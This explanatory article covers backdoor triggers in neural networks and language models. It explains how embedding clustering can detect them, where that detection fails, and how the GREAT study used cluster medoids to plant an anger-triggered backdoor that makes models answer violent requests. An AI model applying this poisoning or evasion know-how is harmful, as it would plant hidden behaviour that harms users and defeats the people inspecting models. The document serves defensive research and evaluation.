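# Finding backdoor triggers by clustering model embeddings, and where the method fails

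## Backdoors, triggers and embeddings

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so it passes ordinary tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes backdoors from cruder ways of corrupting training data, which lower a model's accuracy on all inputs and so show up in those tests.

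Some methods for finding backdoors analyze the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally. They collect these vectors for many inputs, reduce them to a few dimensions, often with principal component analysis (PCA, a projection onto the directions along which the data vary most), and group them with a clustering algorithm such as k-means. Defenders use this procedure to look for altered examples in training data, and attackers have used much the same steps to choose triggers.

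### How altered data create a backdoor

The standard example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from a network that locates and classifies US road signs, with 8,612 training images grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied stop-sign images, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, relabeled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They did this with three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

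The resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which the average does not show. A careful buyer might have noticed that drop, but could not have inferred from it that the trigger was a sticker. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

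The attacker need not touch the training procedure for this to work. Training searches for the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that give the smallest total error over all examples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the search on poisoned data as

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \Big( \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i) \Big)$$

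where $L$ measures the error on one example, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the tildes mark altered inputs and their labels. The clean stop signs lower the first sum only if the network outputs "stop", and the stickered ones lower the second only if it outputs "speed limit". Weights that respond to the sticker satisfy both. The network ends up with a rule, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) puts it in defining backdoors: if the trigger is present, produce the attacker's output, and otherwise change nothing.

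A person can easily spot stop signs in a folder of speed-limit signs. Attackers who expect someone to inspect the data can use what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack. They add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. According to NIST, such attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

Language models that write free text have no such class labels, but their preference training depends on a similar human judgement. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. In a common version, described in *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model first learns to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model from the first stage as the reference point. An attacker among the annotators adds a trigger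 to some prompts and, for those prompts, swaps which answer is marked as better.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole training set or a single class. Guo and colleagues define a rate for each, dividing the number of poisoned examples by the total number of poisoned and clean ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors with 250 altered images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They count this as 5% of the target class, which is about 0.5% of the whole set. Because all the poisoned images carry the target label, an inspector who checks the data one class at a time finds a rate in the target class roughly ten times higher than the rate in the whole set.

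With large language models, the poisoning rate can be far smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make all of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The outcome in these experiments depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text, so a tiny poisoning rate does not rule out a working backdoor.

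### Fixed and distributional triggers

A fixed trigger, such as the sticker, is always the same word, phrase or image patch. A harmless example in text comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers deliberately trained backdoors into them. When a user appends the mock-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English prompt, the model continues in French. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 99% for such triggers in these models.

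A distributional trigger is a class of inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. No list of strings could cover every sentence that activates it. A plain question about the title of the fourth book doesn't activate the backdoor, though it is on the same topic, because it lacks the obsessive tone.

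Dutta and colleagues explain why an attacker might make the extra effort to use a distributional trigger. Rare-word triggers seldom occur in ordinary use and are easy to detect. A natural phrase is less conspicuous, but the user's wording still has to match it closely. A distributional trigger can fire on text people write of their own accord, provided the model has learned the class and not merely memorised its training examples.

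The two kinds are less distinct in a trained model than in the attacker's plan. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to their fixed trigger and found that these mostly failed to set off the backdoor. In contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the attacks it covers, replacing the original trigger with other words also produced the harmful responses. Both results can be right because the attacks and models differ. An inspector who finds a phrase that sets off a backdoor may not have found the one the attacker used.

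### Embeddings and layers

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Gu and colleagues,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_0$ is the input itself and $a_i$ is the vector of activations at layer $i$. An embedding is the vector by which the model represents an input at a chosen layer. Two inputs with similar embeddings are, for the rest of the computation, similar inputs.

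Detection depends on the choice of layer. In image networks, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. Tran and colleagues found that their detection method worked on many of the later layers but failed on the raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures obscure a small mark. Language models also require a choice of token, because text enters them as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each layer holds a separate vector for every token. Antoun and colleagues used the vector at the last token of the trigger phrase because earlier work on the same models had traced the trigger's signal through that position. Someone who does not know the trigger cannot choose the token this way.

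A triggered input can have an unusual embedding even when the network gives it the same label as a clean input. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that this is because the network assigns the label for a different reason. For example, a poisoned network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed limits. The first image has the features of a speed limit, while the second has those of a stop sign and the sticker, so their activations should differ. Tran and colleagues add that, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training tends to produce weights that amplify it, which moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in one of their road-sign networks, whose last convolutional layer contained three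 groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was in the picture.

Every clustering method in this area assumes that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in embedding space, a property called separability. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the model produces the same output for both kinds of input, so the difference between them has to shrink somewhere before that output.

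The Gaperon models allow a fairly strict test, because an ordinary translation request can also produce French output. Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with translation requests and random training text. They used sparse autoencoders, which decompose an embedding into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and looked for single features that were active on the trigger and inactive elsewhere. They scored each feature by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, with autoencoders trained on the models' ordinary training mixture, the best feature scored 0.946 at layer 15 and 0.296 at layer 26. Someone who inspected only layer 26 could easily have missed the trigger. The task was also easier than finding an unknown group of inputs without labels, because Antoun and colleagues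 knew what they were looking for.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal vectors towards those of benign requests. The triggered requests stayed well away from the same requests without the trigger, so they are harder to detect when compared with benign prompts than with untriggered harmful ones.

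### Three inspection tasks

"Checking for a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and an inspector has different material for each. The division below follows Guo and colleagues.

| Task | What the inspector judges | Training data and labels | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned examples in a training set | Each training example | Yes | Yes, from a model trained on the suspect data |
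| Deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor | The model as a whole | Usually not, though perhaps some clean test data | Sometimes; otherwise only queries and outputs |
| Flagging triggered inputs in use | Each input as it arrives | Usually not, though perhaps some clean test data | Sometimes; otherwise only queries and outputs |

Only someone who has the training data can search it for triggers, and that is usually whoever trains the model. Activation Clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, does this by splitting the embeddings of each class in two. The inspector first trains a model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor in the data, and then takes the embeddings from that model. If Tran and colleagues are right about amplification, the trigger would be much less visible in the embeddings of a model that never learned it. Even a model trained on clean data can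 have a backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that attackers can also tamper with the weights after training, which leaves no trace in the data.

A company that downloads a finished model is in a weaker position. If it has the weights, it can compute embeddings for any input, but it does not know which inputs to try. It can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the output, though NIST notes that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern. It can also let the model generate text freely and look for memorised training examples. In the Harry Potter experiments, only one of 512 such generations was related to the backdoor, and it was the question about *Goblet of Fire*, which does not activate the backdoor.

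A deployed system receives inputs one at a time and has to act on each immediately. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a slow detector is of little use. *STAR* (2026) raises the same objection to existing checks on prompts and outputs, many of which query the model repeatedly with altered versions of each input. Triggers without a fixed form are again harder to detect. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which two defences of this type, ONION and RAP, failed against triggers consisting of an added sentence, a writing style or a sentence structure.

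In all three tasks, clustering a model's own embeddings requires access to its internals, so an inspector who can only send queries and read answers cannot use this method.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs from the target class, because a network could correctly classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker as a speed limit even without a backdoor. Distributional triggers need two rates. Dutta and colleagues report one for triggers used in training and another for new triggers from the same class, and only the second shows whether the attack generalises. The rate can be above zero even for a clean model, because it also makes mistakes on altered inputs.

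Two further rates describe a detector:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of poisoned examples the detector flags, $FN$ the number of poisoned examples it misses, $FP$ the number of clean examples it flags, and $TN$ the number of clean examples it doesn't flag. The same formulas apply to judging trained models or screening inputs to a deployed model, except that they count models or inputs instead of examples.

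A detector with good true and false positive rates can still leave an inspector with many clean images to check. Suppose a class holds 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 240 poisoned images and 250 clean ones, so about half of the flagged images are clean. On a full dataset of 50,000 clean images and the same 250 poisoned ones, a detector with the same rates flags 2,500 clean images, and only about one flagged image in eleven is poisoned. In both cases the detector misses ten poisoned images, and the inspector cannot tell from the two rates whether ten are enough to keep the backdoor working. Tran and colleagues tested this by removing the images with the highest scores, retraining the network from scratch and measuring the attack success rate again.

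## How to project embeddings and choose representative examples

A training set of 50,000 examples is too large to read. Clustering the embeddings can cut the job to reading a few examples from each cluster, provided the clusters reflect something real in the data. The common procedure is:

1. Choose a model, a layer and a token position, and compute one embedding per input.
2. Scale the embeddings to equal length and subtract their average.
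3. Project them onto the top $r$ principal directions.
4. Group the projected points into $k$ clusters with k-means.
5. In each cluster, take the example nearest the average as the medoid, the example that represents the cluster.
6. Measure how well the clusters fit, usually with the silhouette score.

Dutta and colleagues used the first five steps to choose triggers for an attack. Activation Clustering, a defence by Chen and colleagues, follows the same outline but uses a different projection and does not pick medoids.

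Six inputs with two-dimensional embeddings are enough to show the arithmetic and most of what can go wrong:

$$(-5,1),\ (-4,0),\ (-3,-1),\ (5,1),\ (4,0),\ (3,-1)$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The example also skips the scaling to equal length, to keep the numbers simple.

### Computing and preparing the embeddings

For a classifier, the last hidden layer is a reasonable place to start. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected poisoned images better with that layer alone than when they included earlier layers, which they suggest may only add noise. Dutta and colleagues took their embeddings from the second-to-last layer of a language model. But the French trigger in the Gaperon models was much clearer at layer 15 than at layer 26, so it makes sense to try several layers when inspecting a language model.

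In a language model that reads from left to right, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. The last token's vector is the natural default for the embedding because only it can reflect the whole input. However, using it can produce clusters of inputs that merely end the same way, for example with a question mark. Ending every input with the same short text reduces this problem. Averaging the vectors of all tokens avoids it, but then a short trigger in a long document has little effect on the average.

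Scaling divides each embedding by its length. Without it, the largest differences between embeddings may be differences in length, which often have little to do with content. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) gives an example by projecting word-frequency vectors of posts from five newsgroups onto two dimensions. The points form a cone with its tip at zero, and the groups are no longer distinguishable. Schubert notes that the first principal component of such data often captures overall vector length. But if a trigger makes embeddings longer, scaling removes part of the evidence. Running the analysis both with and without scaling takes little compute.

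Subtracting the average embedding (centring) removes whatever all the inputs have in common. If every input in the collection is angry, the projection mostly shows how angry inputs differ from each other. That suits an attacker who wants a varied set of angry triggers. An inspector needs the collection to include untriggered inputs too, because otherwise centring will remove the trigger.

### Projecting onto principal components

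PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the $n$ embeddings $e_i$, whose average is $\bar e$:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)(e_i-\bar e)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along its direction. If the columns of $U$ are the $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues, the projected point is

$$z = U^\top(e-\bar e)$$

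The six points average to $(0,0)$. Their squared horizontal coordinates add up to 100, their squared vertical coordinates add up to 4, and the products of each point's two coordinates add up to 0. The first principal direction is therefore the horizontal axis, which accounts for 100/104, or about 96%, of the variance. With $r=1$, each point keeps only its horizontal coordinate, so the six projected values are -5, -4, -3, 5, 4 and 3.

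Embeddings are projected before clustering because, as Chen and colleagues point out, near and far points become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. This is a serious problem for any algorithm that groups points by distance.

A common way to set $r$ is to keep enough directions to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%:

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

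where $d$ is the full number of dimensions. Dutta and colleagues instead tried different values and measured how well the resulting attack worked. They settled on $r=10$. With fewer components the selected triggers represented the target class less well, and with many more the projection included unrelated meaning, which led to more harmful answers on inputs outside that class. Chen and colleagues also used ten components and got roughly equal results with six and fourteen.

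Both groups settled on $r = 10$, but this is weak evidence that ten suits other data. An attacker can also tune $r$ by measuring the attack's success, whereas an inspector doesn't know which examples are poisoned and has nothing to tune against. Repeating the analysis at several values of $r$ is more useful, because a cluster that appears at only one of them is probably an accident of the projection.

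### Finding clusters and medoids

K-means looks for $k$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\text{SSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert z_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

The standard algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, it could start on the six projected values with centres at -5 and -4. In the first round, only the point at -5 goes to the first centre. The other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 1. In the next round, -4 and -3 are closer to the first centre, so they join its cluster. The centres move to -4 and 4, where they stay. The error is now 4, compared with 100 for a single cluster.

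K-means always stops, but it may not find the best solution. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, as Schubert notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Practitioners usually run k-means from many random starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

A cluster's centre is the average of its embeddings, and usually no actual input has exactly that embedding. The inspector therefore reads the input nearest the centre, called the medoid. In the example, the medoids are at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$.

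Many statisticians use the word more strictly. *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) defines a medoid as the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. The two definitions agree if the distances are squared, because for a cluster of $m$ points with average $\mu$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 = m\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j-\mu\rVert^2$$

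and the last term is the same for every candidate $z_i$. With ordinary distances they can differ. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 have an average of 4, so the member nearest the average is 3, but 2 has the smallest total distance to the others. The outlier at 14 pulls the average towards itself and has much less effect on the strict medoid. *K-Models* (2026) gives this robustness as a reason to cluster around medoids from the start, along with the freedom to use any measure of dissimilarity.

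Dutta and colleagues use both definitions. Their algorithm picks the trigger nearest the average, while their theoretical argument for why such triggers generalise assumes the one with the smallest total distance. In compact clusters the choice should rarely matter, but in a cluster with a few distant members the argument may not apply exactly to the trigger the algorithm picks.

### When the trigger is not what varies most

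Suppose the trigger in the six-point example raises the vertical coordinate to 1, so that $(-5,1)$ and $(5,1)$ are the poisoned inputs. Projecting onto one dimension keeps 96% of the variance but removes the only coordinate that distinguishes them from the clean inputs. K-means then puts one poisoned input in each cluster, and both medoids are clean, so an inspector who reads only the medoids finds neither poisoned input.

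Keeping both dimensions doesn't help. Splitting the points into left and right gives an error of 8, while separating the two poisoned points from the other four gives 101. If k-means starts with centres at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-0.5)$, it stops at the second split because every point is already nearest its own centre. But the usual precaution of running k-means from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest error would discard this split.

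K-means goes wrong here because the clusters differ along a direction in which the data vary little, and a direction with more variance dominates the distances. Schubert lists this among the standard situations in which k-means fails. One remedy is whitening, which divides each principal component by its standard deviation so that each has a variance of 1. Whitening brings the errors of the two splits close together, but the incorrect left-right split of the six points still has a slightly lower error (6.24) than the split that isolates the poisoned points (7.5). Whitening can also do harm, because it enlarges directions that contain only noise.

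Independent component analysis (ICA) goes a step further. It treats the data as a mixture,

$$X = AS$$

where the rows of $S$ are hidden factors that vary independently of one another and $A$ describes how they combine in the observed dimensions. PCA produces components that are merely uncorrelated. Independence is a stronger condition, and to find it ICA depends on the factors not following a normal distribution, as *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) explains. In practice the data are usually reduced with PCA, centred and whitened first. ICA then looks for the directions along which the values look least like a normal distribution.

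Chen and colleagues found that ICA separated poisoned examples better than PCA. Whitening, rather than the independence of the components, probably explains at least part of the improvement. Standard versions of ICA whiten the points and then rotate them, which doesn't change the distances between them. If the inspector keeps all the components, k-means therefore works with the same distances after ICA as after PCA with whitening. An inspector could test this explanation by running whitened PCA alongside ICA.

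The rotation does matter when a person reads the components one at a time. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) reports that ICA components of word embeddings tend to have a few large values and many small ones, which makes it easier to interpret an axis as a specific meaning. A rare trigger could produce such an axis, with large values only for the poisoned inputs, but the evidence comes from ordinary vocabulary, not backdoors. Some components may contain only noise, according to *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022). ICA also doesn't rank its components by variance as PCA does. The same paper presents this as an advantage for describing words, but it means an inspector has no obvious component to read first. If PCA has already removed the trigger's direction, ICA cannot recover it.

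### Scoring the clusters and choosing k

The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

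The score is close to 1 for a point well inside its own cluster, about 0 for a point on the border, and negative for a point that is closer on average to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. In the one-dimensional example, the point at -5 is on average 1.5 away from the other points in its group and 9 away from those in the other group, so its score is (9 - 1.5)/9, or 0.83. The average over all six points is also 0.83.

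Scores for real embeddings can be much lower even when the clusters are useful. The highest that Chen and colleagues report for a poisoned class is 0.33. The full calculation also needs the distance between every pair of points, which is slow for large datasets. *Medoid Silhouette clustering with automatic cluster number selection* (2023) describes a faster version that uses only distances to the cluster centres or medoids. If every point belongs to its nearest centre, this version is never negative, so an inspector loses the warning that a negative score gives.

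The sum of squared errors cannot choose $k$, because it goes down whenever k-means gets another centre. In the example it falls from 4 with two clusters to 2.5 with three, although the third cluster only breaks up a natural group. The silhouette score falls from 0.83 to 0.49, which correctly favours two. Many analysts plot the error against $k$ and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. Schubert advises against this. The curve has a similar shape for almost any data, including points scattered evenly over a square, and the apparent position of the elbow depends on the scale of the axes. He recommends alternatives such as the variance ratio criterion:

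$$\text{VRC} = \frac{(\text{SSE}_1-\text{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\text{SSE}_k/(n-k)}$$

This score measures how much the clusters reduce the error, with a penalty for using more clusters. For the six projected values, the score is 96 with two clusters and 58.5 with three.

It is harder to tell whether the data contain any clusters at all. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, and the silhouette score and variance ratio criterion are defined only for two or more. In Schubert's tests, the silhouette score was highest at four clusters for evenly scattered points and at three for a single bell-shaped cloud. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of centres, correctly indicated one cluster in both cases.

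The gap statistic compares the clustering error with the error on random data. It correctly gave one cluster for the bell-shaped cloud but not for the evenly scattered points. Chen and colleagues had little success using it to decide between one cluster and two. No single index is reliable enough to show that a class contains a separate group. If clean data of the same kind are available, an inspector can cluster them with the same settings to see what scores they produce.

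Sometimes the purpose determines $k$. Chen and colleagues set it to two because they wanted to separate poisoned examples from clean ones within a class. Dutta and colleagues turned each medoid into one trigger in the attack, so they used 100 or 2,000 clusters depending on how much of the training data the attacker could alter. Neither number is an estimate of how many natural groups the data contain. For an inspector looking for a rare trigger, using too many clusters is the less serious mistake because it means extra medoids to read, while using too few can leave the poisoned examples hidden in a much larger clean cluster.

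### Alternatives to k-means

K-means works best when clusters are round and of similar width. When clusters differ in width or stretch in one direction, Schubert recommends Gaussian mixture models, which fit a separate normal distribution to each cluster. For curved or irregular shapes, he suggests density-based methods such as DBSCAN.

DBSCAN joins points that lie within a chosen radius of one another, as long as enough of them are close together, and leaves isolated points unassigned. The user doesn't have to set $k$. In the original two-dimensional example, with a minimum group size of two points, any radius from about 1.42 to just under 6 gives the same two clusters. A smaller radius leaves all six points unassigned, and a radius of 6 or more merges them into one cluster.

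This wide range suggests that the two groups are real. In practice, embeddings are seldom so neatly grouped, and choosing the radius can be as difficult as choosing $k$. DBSCAN may also label a small, sparse group of poisoned examples as noise, so an inspector who uses it should read the unassigned inputs too. Chen and colleagues found k-means faster and more accurate than DBSCAN, Gaussian mixtures and affinity propagation. But their poisoned examples separated clearly from the clean ones, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do best on a less distinct group.

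### Reading t-SNE and UMAP pictures

Papers on backdoors often include two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, many of them made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods try to keep neighbouring points together but don't preserve other distances. Analysts typically compute the plots from PCA output, according to *All the single cells* (2024), a guide to single-cell biology, where such plots are routine. The plots therefore omit anything PCA discarded.

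For each point $x_i$, t-SNE gives every other point $x_j$ a weight that depends on how close it is:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm combines the weights for each pair of points, then arranges the points on the page so that a similar set of weights, computed from distances on the page, matches the combined weights as closely as possible. It sets a different width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. As a result, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear equally large, so the size of a cluster in the picture does not measure its spread in the original embedding space.

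The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with strong ones.

The squared distances between the six points range from 2 to 100. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance gives a new set of six points, in more dimensions, whose distances all lie between 100.01 and 100.50. The average silhouette score drops from 0.76 for the original two-dimensional points to about 0.003, yet t-SNE can produce the same plots for both sets. The order of the distances stays the same, so a plot can still show the correct nearest neighbours while greatly exaggerating how separate the groups are.

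Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE can hide real structure. When they added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, the plot no longer showed two clusters. An attacker who can add training examples might exploit this. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often appeared inside ordinary clusters. A few unusual poisoned examples could therefore look ordinary in the plot.

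UMAP needs similar caution. *All the single cells* warns that the distances between groups in a UMAP plot are meaningless and that repeated runs give different layouts. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) includes an example in which clusters that look well defined are an artefact of the method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published work and found that analysts commonly interpret the distances anyway.

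The same review cites research that rates t-SNE and UMAP as the most suitable methods for finding clusters by eye, and PCA as unsuitable. This is compatible with the proofs if the inspector uses the plot only to find possible groups. The inspector can then compute a group's silhouette score from the original embeddings or their PCA projection, and redo the plot with different random seeds to see whether the group remains.

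## How representative triggers were used to plant a backdoor

In *GREAT*, first posted in October 2025, Dutta and colleagues used medoids to plant a backdoor triggered by an angry tone. They altered preference data so that a language model would answer violent requests when the user also wrote something angry. The model should still refuse the same requests in a neutral tone, and an angry remark added to a harmless request should change nothing. Because the trigger is distributional, it has to work with angry phrases that the attacker never put in the training data.

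An attacker can include only a limited number of phrases, so Dutta and colleagues tested whether medoids are a better choice than random phrases. Medoids usually did better, often by a wide margin, though the reason is less clear.

### Choosing the phrases

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, generated more than 5,000 short angry phrases from prompts that varied the topic, the situation, the dialect and the intensity of the anger. The training set contained 4,700 of them. Three people checked a tenth of the training phrases, with GPT-5 resolving unclear cases, and found that anger was the main emotion in about 97% of those checked.

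Dutta and colleagues then embedded the 4,700 phrases with the pretrained model they meant to attack and used PCA and k-means to pick medoids. They kept 100 medoids at a poisoning rate of 1% and 2,000 at 10%.

Both rates are shares of the whole dataset used for direct preference optimization. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), another study of poisoned preferences, reports that this dataset has 42,537 examples. The attacker therefore alters about 425 examples at the lower rate, with each medoid appearing about four times, and about 4,250 at the higher rate, with each medoid appearing about twice.

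### Success on unseen phrases

Dutta and colleagues compared the medoids with an equal number of random phrases from the same collection, and with a fixed trigger, a single rare token taken from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In that earlier work, altering 0.5% of the annotations was enough to corrupt the reward model, which scores answers during training. The backdoor survived the rest of the training only when more annotations were altered, at rates the paper calls probably impractical.

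On triggers seen in training, the three attacks did about equally well. With Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning, the success rates were 87.4% for the fixed token, 82.6% for random phrases and 86.1% for medoids. They differed much more on angry phrases that the model had not seen:

| Model | Fixed token, 1% | 100 random phrases, 1% | 100 medoids, 1% | Fixed token, 10% | 2,000 random phrases, 10% | 2,000 medoids, 10% |
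|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 20.0 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 32.0 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.0 | 43.8 | 56.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 38.8 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9 | 57.1 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 57.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.7 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 53.2 | 62.6 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 62.4 | 71.7 | 51.2 | 63.4 | 85.6 |

*Attack success rate on unseen angry phrases, in percent, from Dutta and colleagues. The percentages in the headings are poisoning rates.*

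For Llama-3.1-8B at 10%, the medoids worked almost as well on new phrases as on old ones, while the random phrases lost 19 points. For OPT-1.3B at 1%, the medoids and random phrases performed almost equally well.

The fixed-token attack taught the model to respond to one rare token. The angry test phrases did not contain that token, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to about half of the violent requests. The model is unlikely to have learned to recognise anger from a single token. The poisoning may have weakened its refusals in general, or the model may have answered many of these requests even without the poisoning. Some of the 85.6% for medoids probably has the same cause, so the gain of 34 points over the fixed token better measures what the angry phrases added. The main results compare the attacks only with each other. Testing the same requests on a model trained with clean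 preferences would show how much harm the poisoning caused.

The unintended harm rate is the share of harmful answers to inputs that should not activate the backdoor. Dutta and colleagues measured it on 50 violent requests without a trigger, 100 harmless requests without a trigger and 50 harmless requests with one. The rate was not noticeably higher with medoids than with the other triggers. For Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning, it was 28.0% with the fixed token and 28.1% with either random phrases or medoids. For OPT-1.3B, it was 17.0% with the fixed token, 17.3% with random phrases and 13.3% with medoids.

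A rate of 28.1%, or about 56 harmful answers out of 200, is still high for a model that is supposed to behave normally without its trigger. Only 50 of the requests were violent, so the model must have given at least six harmful answers to harmless requests. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were harmful, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 98.5% of a sample of 200.

### How precise the rates are

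Each rate rests on 200 prompts. If the true success rate is $p$ and there are $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 2.5 percentage points for the rate of 85.6% and 3.4 for the rate of 63.4%. The gap between the rates is 22.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 30, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. For OPT-1.3B at 1%, the gap is 1.2 points with a margin of almost 10 either way, so either method could have a moderate advantage.

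By the same calculation, the gap between medoids and random phrases is larger than its margin of error in three of the six models at 1% and in five at 10%. If both attacks were tested on the same prompts, the true margins of error are probably somewhat smaller. The medoids did better in all twelve comparisons, but the comparisons share data and so are not independent.

Dutta and colleagues report much smaller margins, such as 0.7 points for the rate of 85.6%. A single run on 200 prompts can only produce a multiple of 0.5%, so their figures must be averages over several runs. The margins probably describe the variation between those runs. If so, they leave out the error that comes from testing on these 200 prompts rather than others.

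### New topics, other emotions and a different encoder

The unseen phrases came from the same generated collection as the training phrases and covered the same topics, so a model could do well on them by learning what people in the collection were angry about. To check this, Dutta and colleagues generated phrases on two new topics. At 10% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers in 48.8% of cases with the fixed token, 59.0% with random phrases and 86.9% with medoids. The medoids did as well on the new topics as on the familiar ones.

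Results for the random phrases varied more across models. In OPT-1.3B their success rate fell from 70.5% to 31.0%, about the same as for the fixed token, and in Llama-3.2-1B it fell by 17 percentage points. In the other four models it fell by less than five points or not at all.

This is good evidence that the backdoor does not depend on the topic, but weaker evidence that it responds to real anger, because the new phrases came from the same generation procedure and reused the same combinations of style. The model may have learned to recognize how GPT-4.1 writes anger on request, so messages from angry people would be a harder test.

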